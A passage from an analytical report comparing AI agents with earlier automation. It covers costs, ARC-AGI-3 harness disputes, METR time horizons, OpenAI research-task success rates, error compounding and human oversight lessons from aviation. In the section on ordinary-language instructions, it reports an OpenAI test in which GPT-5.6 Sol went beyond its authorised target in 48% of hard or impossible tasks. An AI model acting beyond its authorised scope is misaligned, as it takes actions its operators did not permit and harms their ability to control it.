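| Purpose-built program | £20,000 | £0.10 |

The purpose-built program becomes cheaper than the employee after 20,000/(40 − 0.10), or about 502 runs. The agent becomes cheaper than the employee after 50/(40 − 8), or 2 runs. The program becomes cheaper than the agent after about 2,526 runs. With these costs, the employee is cheapest for a task that occurs once, the agent for one that occurs between 2 and 2,525 times, and the program for anything more frequent.

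A firm with 300 different tasks that each occur 20 times a year spends £240,000 a year on having employees do them. Building 300 programs would cost £6 million, so the firm would never have automated this work. Agents would do it for £63,000 in the first year, including £15,000 for writing and trying out the instructions. But if the agent failed half the time and an employee had to redo the work, the average cost of a run would rise from £8 to £28. It would then take 5 runs of a task to justify using the agent, and the first year would cost £183,000.

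The price of each run also has to cover a share of the model's training cost. If training costs £1 billion and customers run 10 billion tasks, that share is 10p.

Earlier technology also made the next task cheaper. Changing the pattern on a Jacquard loom meant changing the cards, and numerical control let a factory make a new part by changing the tape. Numerical control saved less than its supporters expected because somebody had to prepare the tape. According to Noble, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told the Air Force in 1955 that for some jobs, manual programming cost enough to cancel out the savings from the machine.

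MIT's answer was Automatically Programmed Tools, or APT. Its designers wrote a general program for moving a cutting tool through space, and users supplied the details of each part. *Automatically Programmed Tools*, a 1959 MIT Science Reporter broadcast, presented it as a breakthrough that had removed many of the difficulties of numerical control. But the system needed the largest computers available, and its early programmers were all professional mathematicians. APT reduced the cost of preparing each new part for one family of machines, but it didn't help with a factory's other work, such as preparing invoices.

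Agents can also reduce the cost of purpose-built automation. If an agent could write the firm's £20,000 program for £500, then after 57 runs the program would be cheaper than using the agent directly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, propose something like this for factories. Language-model agents work out what equipment a job needs, write the control program, test it and install it. The finished program runs the equipment by fixed rules, so the language model doesn't have to choose every physical movement.

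The researchers tried this on a small workstation with a conveyor, two sensors and a robot arm. The first job was to sort cubes into three storage places in turn. The agents produced a program that stopped the conveyor when a cube reached the robot, let the cube settle, had the robot move it to a free place and restarted the conveyor. If every place was full, the program kept the conveyor stopped and waited for a person. In a second trial, the researchers added a camera, and the agents revised the program to sort cubes by appearance.

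A person still had to supply a detailed file with the coordinates, materials and sorting rules, and to confirm things on site. During the workstation's setup, the agents' design decisions were hard to trace, and the agents didn't always keep to their assigned responsibilities. They also struggled to diagnose faults and verify how the equipment behaved. Nosrati and colleagues take a conservative view of such work, describing language models as tools that extend what control engineers can do, "not as replacements".

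In Liu and colleagues' design, the agents take over the engineer's job and write a sorter's control program from a description of the task. The sorter would have been familiar in the 1970s, but having a machine write its program would have been new. Whether the design counts as a new kind of automation therefore depends on whether one looks at the sorter or at how it was programmed.

### Instructions in ordinary language

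People have long wanted to instruct machines in something like English. According to Noble, an MIT programmer named Siegel had built a machine-tool system with an "English-like" vocabulary by the spring of 1955. APT, whose development Douglas Ross led, had its own language, in which users had to end each statement with a double dollar sign.

Programming languages that look like English still work like any other code. Their designers give each word one meaning, and the computer rejects a statement that doesn't fit the grammar. By contrast, a manager who asks an agent to find out why last month's sales report is wrong has stated a goal but left out most of the specification, so the agent has to identify the report, decide what would count as wrong and guess which files it may change.

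This means the instruction takes little effort to write, but the agent may fill the gaps badly. It may even act on something outside its task. A numerically controlled milling machine could ruin a part by following a wrong instruction, but it couldn't switch to a different part on its own. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test itself, so the zero needs independent confirmation. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company has since abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

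### Unfamiliar games

Acting sensibly in situations nobody planned for is the hardest of the four features to test, because a test designer has to create a situation the system's developers haven't prepared it for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is one attempt at such a test. People can solve every game, even though players receive no instructions and have to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

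GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

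TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's score was mostly due to the harness. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

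OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness.

The Standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies, since every model works under the same conditions. The higher score is also relevant to what a learned system can do. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games. It lets the model keep its train of thought between moves, as a person can. TNW's figures therefore show how much memory matters on a connected task, but they aren't evidence that engineers had solved the games in advance.

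ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This rules out blind trial and error as an explanation. In its notes, Astra used a shorthand it had invented to record the objects, their positions and the rules it had found, and then planned several moves ahead. In another setup, which let it run its own code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols.

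NASA's Remote Agent relied on a model that engineers wrote by hand, whereas Astra built its own models of the games while it played them.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim that the system has general intelligence. The games are small, they have definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, none of which is reliably true elsewhere. The developers also knew what kind of games to expect, though not the particular ones in the private test set. Live Science reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows across several applications.

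Live Science also cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who object that OpenAI changed some of its published figures around the launch. An early draft gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. The change may be innocent, because ARC Prize lists 98.6% for Astra's maximum setting in the Provider Adapter and 99.9% for a lower one. Choosing the best of six settings does make the model look better, but the lowest of the six scores was 96.7%.

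### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference between two machines is one of degree if the earlier machine could have matched the newer one with more of what it already had, such as parameters, examples or computing power. By that standard, finding a program by search is a difference of degree. The self-tuning regulator searched for one number, the tokamak controller for tens of thousands, and a language model's training searches for billions. Karpathy would probably consider the change more important, since he calls learned software a new paradigm. His argument is based on what the search can now find, and control theorists are right that engineers have used the method for more than sixty years.

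The fall in the cost of automating one more task is also a matter of degree. Cards, tapes and APT all reduced that cost, and this history fits Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder of generality well. But a large enough fall changes which work is worth automating. The firm with 300 small tasks would never have got 300 programs written for them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that writing an instruction is a small part of what it costs a firm to adopt AI, and the £50 in the example does leave out the cost of reorganising the work around the agent.

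Accepting goals in ordinary language is better described as a difference of kind. Adding words to APT would have made it a larger code, with more fixed meanings for users to learn, and it would still have rejected a request that left out the details. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute this and call ordinary language one more rung on their ladder, but the ladder measures programmers' effort, and any difference looks like one of degree on that scale.

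The strongest candidate for a difference in kind is a learned system's ability to work out for itself how an unfamiliar situation behaves. Earlier machines could adapt, but only within a description that people had given them, such as the regulator's equation, Remote Agent's model or the rules of chess. A larger version of any of these machines would have needed a longer description. Critics of Astra's scores dispute how much of this ability the model has, and ARC Prize doubts that success in closed games carries over to open-ended work. Astra's results show that a machine can do without a human-written description in small worlds with fixed rules, but the evidence for larger, messier worlds is much weaker.

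## Whether growing task length on tests carries over to real work

Performance in small games is little guide to how well agents cope with larger, messier worlds, so many forecasts use METR's time horizon instead. Its tasks come mostly from software, but they resemble work that people are paid to do. The horizon has grown very quickly, but it is harder to establish whether that growth carries over to ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published internal figures since September 2026 that help answer this.

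### The trend since 2023

METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, at around 50 minutes in its first paper on the subject, in March 2025. A later version of the paper, by Kwa and colleagues, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for other models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
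|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These values are not fully settled. METR has also given 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, and its estimates shift when it changes its tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to create Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

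From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. It doubled every 6.3 months up to o1 and every 3.4 months after it, so growth appears to have sped up. The size of the change is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value is 5 hours, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months after o1, a much smaller acceleration, and if it is 66 hours, every 2.1 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee warns that the apparent acceleration over those last few months may be a statistical artefact.

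The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming.

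METR compared several curves for the growth in task length among models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data can't rule out a later slowdown or show when one would begin.

### What a doubling means

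On METR's graph, a rise from 5 minutes to 10 takes up the same space as a rise from 5 hours to 10. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two represent equal progress. METR's original formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In one of their alternatives, they replaced this assumption with a flexible curve *f*:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

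Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI *j* completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and $\alpha_j$ measures that AI's ability. The curve *f* cannot decrease, but the data otherwise determine its shape, and it is the same for all 26 AIs. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. It is close to straight, except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Their models were also better than METR's method at predicting results held back from the fitting.

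Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that *β* is 0.6, and that *f* rises by 0.1 for each doubling between 2 and 32 minutes and by 1 for each doubling after that. Moving an AI's horizon from 2 minutes to 32 takes four doublings but raises *α* by only 4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, enough to lift a 50% chance of success on a task to 56%. The next four doublings bring the horizon to about eight and a half hours and raise *α* by 2.4, enough to lift a 50% chance to 92%.

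Much of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 was inside the flat stretch, so it may represent a fairly small improvement. The growth from o1 to Opus 4.6 was outside it and took less time. The re-analysis therefore gives little support to the view that AI progress will stall. If anything, it suggests that progress on METR's tasks sped up after 2024. This is only a rough inference, because it combines METR's horizons with Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve.

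The shape of *f* for much longer tasks matters more for forecasts. If *f* had another flat stretch among tasks that take people weeks, a small improvement could increase the horizon from days to months. If *f* became steeper there, the graph would level off even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a bigger advance than another. Lewis argues that the available measures don't provide one because each captures something related to capability but not identical with it.

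Difficulty may not be a single quantity. One task takes a person eight hours because it has many steps, another because it needs rare expertise, and a third because the person types slowly. The first could be hard for a machine and the third trivial, but measuring all three in hours would hide that difference.

One reply is that a trend can be useful for prediction without a theory to explain it. METR found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian also find that the time humans need is a good guide overall to how hard a task is for AI, despite the flat stretch. METR's method doesn't assume exponential growth, since the fitted curves don't use the models' release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth.

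The trend's record as a forecasting tool is mixed, however. Extending it in March 2025 would have correctly predicted rapid growth but badly underestimated the rate. A line from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 gives a doubling time of about six and a half months, and a horizon of about 2 hours and 40 minutes by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than four times as long, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was 5 hours.

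The pace of growth is still easier to establish than the horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the number of months between doublings stays the same.

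An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but can't test this without more data from METR. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the people who did the easier tasks would have needed, and the horizon has been growing faster than the graph shows.

### Tasks unlike the tests

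METR has also estimated time horizons outside software. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If two domains improve at the same rate, a difference in their horizons amounts to a delay. When the horizon in one domain is *r* times as long as in another, and both double every *D* months, the weaker domain reaches the stronger one's current level after

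$$D\log_2 r$$

months. For example, if AI's horizon were 12 hours in programming and a hundredth of that, about 7 minutes, in some kind of office work, it would take about 27 months to close the gap at a doubling time of four months. If the office work improved at half the speed, it would take more than four years. A forecaster therefore needs to know the growth rate in the domain concerned as well as the current horizon. METR's estimates cover only domains where somebody has built a test, and those may be the ones in which AI improves fastest.

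Even within a single domain, tests differ from workplaces. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answers and leaves less room for value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require economical use of a limited resource or have severe consequences for mistakes.

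These differences seem to make the tests easier for AI. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Still, Witkin goes too far, because METR's graph shows a real improvement at well-specified programming, and companies pay for a lot of that work.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to the 50% threshold. He argues that a graph requiring success only half the time doesn't address reliability at all, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the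 result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend but hasn't measured this.

Some evidence suggests that the recent speed-up is limited to work that computers can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on a fourth, WeirdML V2, did not speed up in the same way. That test gives models no external tools, a setup AI developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI has only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed a change.

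METR's November update includes tasks of the opposite kind. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. But the article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Both statements can be true only if a design can pass the bar without being useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

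The models seem to be improving at evaluation design, but nobody can yet convert a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

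AI companies can measure agents on work their employees actually need done. OpenAI published its first figures of this kind in September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration* (2026), and a second post with the same main title followed in November. The second gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
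| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September figures can't simply be added to these. They covered January to July, and OpenAI has since changed its method. They also counted some tasks completed with human help as successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

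Success in the November figures also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks launching one, and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In October, doubling task length from the first band to the second lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, whereas the highest and lowest rates by kind of work in OpenAI's summary were 54 points apart. Some of that 54-point difference may be due to length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.

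In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's graph is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. He estimates that METR's method would give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

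#### Checking Naam's figures

Naam raised his figure to 16 minutes because OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents some ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes failed. The adjustment weakens his own case, but he says it makes little difference to his conclusions.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose every task in the first band takes a person 2.8 hours and every task in the second takes 5.7, the geometric midpoints of the two bands. METR's formula, fitted exactly to those two points, then gives the following horizons:

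| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's, but this is partly luck, because the check leaves out his adjustment and extends a curve far below the shortest task in the two bands. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been under 10 minutes. A higher rate shortens this horizon because it flattens the curve. The 50% horizon would have stayed between about 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes. Naam's figure is plausible, but two bands can't determine it precisely. Success rates for shorter tasks would test it much better.

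The same rough calculation complicates his claim that progress on real work has been slow, because the conclusion can depend on the success rate a forecaster chooses. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The calculation also shows slow growth at 80%, with the horizon rising by only about a third in seven months. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in that time, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace METR found on its own tasks.

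The two horizons can diverge in this way if agents fail at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. An agent might lack access to a system or misunderstand what a colleague wanted. Better models could then complete many more long tasks while continuing to fail at some of the short ones. The large differences between kinds of work at OpenAI are consistent with this explanation, although they don't prove it.

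#### Explaining the gap

Naam's factors of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google depend on estimated 80% horizons, because METR had not measured the models the two companies were using. He based the estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among the models METR had measured, a rise of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. His factors imply 80% horizons on METR's tasks of roughly 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. By his account, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using 4 hours for both companies would lower the factors to 15 and 27, although they were probably using stronger models.

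METR's and OpenAI's human times also reflect different people. METR's are those of a skilled newcomer, while OpenAI's are more likely to reflect how long its own researchers would take. This difference could explain much of the 33-fold gap. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's participants, but says this is too small to explain the gap. A factor of ten would account for 3.3 of the about five doublings in a factor of 33. The maintainers of METR's own software were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors, and dividing 33 by those figures leaves a gap of between 1.8 and 6.6.

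According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, so there is a gap, though its size is uncertain. There is less evidence about Anthropic. Naam criticises the company for not publishing comparable data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it redacted.

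An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. Even if it fails on half of its two-hour tasks, it can save time if a person can quickly tell which half. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are opinions from employees of a company that sells such agents, and the researchers don't pay for the agents themselves.

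TechRadar reports that AI agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. Success rates by task length do not account for the effort people spend on supervision and correction.

### Joining the series to older machines

METR's horizon measures how long tasks take people, so the unattended running times of looms, autopilots and process controllers can't be used to extend METR's graph back two centuries.

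Measuring both earlier automation and AI in human-equivalent time still doesn't make them comparable. The C-54's automatic flight across the Atlantic in 1947 would have taken a person about 12 hours, the same as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so a line between the two would show no progress in 79 years. Around 1960, a computer solved 60 linear equations, which would have taken a person 1,200 hours, 100 times as long as either.

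The comparison fails because a time horizon describes performance across a varied set of tasks, each of which an agent has to attempt from written instructions. Engineers built the C-54's controller for one kind of task, and it could not have begun to follow METR's instructions to find a fault in a program. As the chess example showed, a set of only the tasks a machine was built to do can produce almost any horizon.

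A series of running times for AI agents would have a different weakness, because longer times could mean either that agents are improving or that they are wasting more time. An agent that gets stuck can run for hours without achieving anything, and a better model may finish the same job sooner. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* refers in its title to 3.1 workdays of agent activity, but points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much research. OpenAI's available computing power also grew over the same period.

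A fair series covering both earlier machines and AI systems would have to test them all on the same varied tasks, with no machine prepared for them in advance. Most earlier machines, whether from 1900 or 1980, would score zero, so the older record gives no growth rate that could extend or correct METR's.

Earlier automation illustrates the gap between tests and workplaces. Robots can install windscreens in car factories, but replacing a broken one still takes a technician. Like the factory job, METR's tasks have complete instructions, a clear standard of success and few outside complications. Much of the work at OpenAI is more like the repair job.

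## How machines cope with errors and unplanned events

An error rate that is harmless on a production line can ruin a long project. If a factory robot fits one windscreen badly, the next car is unaffected, but an AI agent that misreads a file early in a software repair may base much of its later work on the mistake.

### Separate parts and dependent steps

Suppose a machine succeeds at 99.9% of its steps. If it makes 1,000 separate parts in one step each, it spoils about one of them. But if the 1,000 steps form a chain, and any error ruins the result, its chance of success is

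$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the machine catches and repairs 95% of its errors, only one step in 20,000 has an error that isn't repaired, and the chance of success rises to $0.99995^{1000} \approx 0.95$. Both calculations assume that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at any other.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around. If a system gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs an error, the longest chain it can complete with probability *s* is about

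$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If the system succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps in a row. Raising the success rate to 99.99% increases that to 6,931 steps, ten times as many, but would barely change the system's score on a test of single steps.

The formula also predicts that the 80% time horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, whatever the value of *p*. In METR's data it is about 20%, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

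In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this model in which the risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a person. He has since withdrawn it, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It then completes 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third, even though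 it is constant within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure rises during a task. In this example, an agent that attempts every one-hour task twice succeeds both times on 45% of them, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the risk rose, the agent would do worse on two-hour tasks than on pairs of one-hour runs. Zhao made this kind of comparison with METR's original data, and the results for five leading models pointed to a rising risk. With the enlarged task set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The risk could also seem to rise because human time is only a loose guide to difficulty. Settling the question would take experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths.

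### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or to know anything else, so the test isolated their ability to keep carrying out simple steps. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, was almost perfect at the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

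The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. The models' errors were therefore not independent, and the simple formula would overestimate how well they perform.

Models that reason in writing before they answer largely avoided this effect. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, although a running total is much simpler than the files and messages an agent must track in a real project.

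Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) cites an analysis of repeated runs by the same models on the same tasks. After an agent made an unusual choice of tool, its next choice was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. The paper also cites figures for an older programming agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Edits that fail once are probably harder, which could explain part of that gap even if one error has no effect on the next.

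*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tries to control for task difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Successful runs stayed closer to the usual set of tools, with an average similarity score of 0.644, compared with 0.585 for failed runs. But the paper defines the usual tools as those that appear in more than half of successful runs, which may account for some of the difference.

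### How often agents recover

The improvement from 37% to 95% in the opening example depends on repairing 95% of errors, but agents in recent tests have repaired far fewer. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop computer tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. At those rates, the chain of 1,000 steps would succeed about 64% and 51% of the time, respectively.

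*SecondChance* (2026) found much lower recovery rates. The best model completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when it received a repair plan. These figures understate what is achievable, because the test includes some errors that nobody could fix. The two studies' rates probably also differ because they count different errors and define recovery differently. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that went on to succeed left the original error in place, so an agent can pass a test without repairing its mistake.

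It isn't clear that noticing a mistake helps an agent recover from it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 runs. In software engineering, agents recovered from 76% of first mistakes whether they noticed them or not. In tasks that involved operating a computer, they recovered from 18% of the mistakes they noticed and 16% of those they didn't.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the first fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

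The simple chain treats an error as either repaired at once or fatal. Wang and colleagues describe a more realistic model in which an error can persist for a while. At each step, the agent repairs it with probability *r*, and it becomes irreversible with probability *b*. The chance that the agent eventually repairs it is

$$\frac{r}{r+b}$$

If *b* is 5%, the agent needs an *r* of 95% to repair 95% of its errors, so it has to fix nearly all of them immediately. If *b* is only 0.5%, an *r* of 9.5% is enough. An engineer can therefore make a system more reliable by giving it more time to repair errors before they do lasting damage, even if it gets no better at finding them.

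### Stopping, redundancy and certification

Earlier automation rarely made errors because it worked in structured environments, and automatic stops, such as the loom's drop wires, kept many of the remaining errors reversible. Toyota applied the same idea to whole assembly lines, where a worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop production.

An aircraft a few metres above the runway can't stop and wait, so automatic landing systems have to keep working after a fault. Engineers achieve this with redundancy. In a system with three independent channels, the two that agree can outvote one that fails.

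If each of the three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three channels, such as a shared software fault, the risk rises to about 1 in a million, and adding more identical channels would hardly reduce it.

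In the 1960s, British regulators required that automatic landing cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings. American and European rules for large aircraft now require each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which usually means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

A manufacturer would need about 30 million test landings without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per landing. That is too many to fly, so engineers analyse how each part can fail and calculate the chance that several failures combine. They supplement this analysis with simulations and flight tests, and regulators examine how the manufacturer developed the software.

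This method suits machines whose designers can explain what each part does. Developers of language models have to rely mainly on testing, which can show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts but becomes impractical long before it could show a failure rate below one in a billion.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most automated systems still rely on people to handle situations their designers didn't plan for. In her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand best and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The remaining work is therefore harder on average than the original job, and the operator has fewer chances to practise it.

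Bainbridge also pointed out that people are poor at watching for events that rarely happen. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, and they need time to work out what the system has been doing. The better the automation works, the less experience its operators get and the more training they need. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, expect people who oversee AI agents to have similar difficulties.

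Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was lost on 1 June 2009 after ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes while it was cruising over the Atlantic on autopilot. All three probes were of the same type and the ice affected them together, so the redundancy didn't help. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the two co-pilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand.

One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered control. At one point the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot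 disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had received no training in manual flying at high altitude or in how to handle unreliable airspeed there. Because the autopilot routinely flew the plane at cruise, they had had little chance to learn on the job. The accident shows how little help a human backup may be without practice. It isn't evidence that autopilots were a mistake, since flying became much safer during the decades in which airliners gained more automation.

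### Tesla's Model 3 line

Trying to remove people too early has also hurt factories. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, using an unusually automated production line. It built 2,425 in the whole last quarter of that year.

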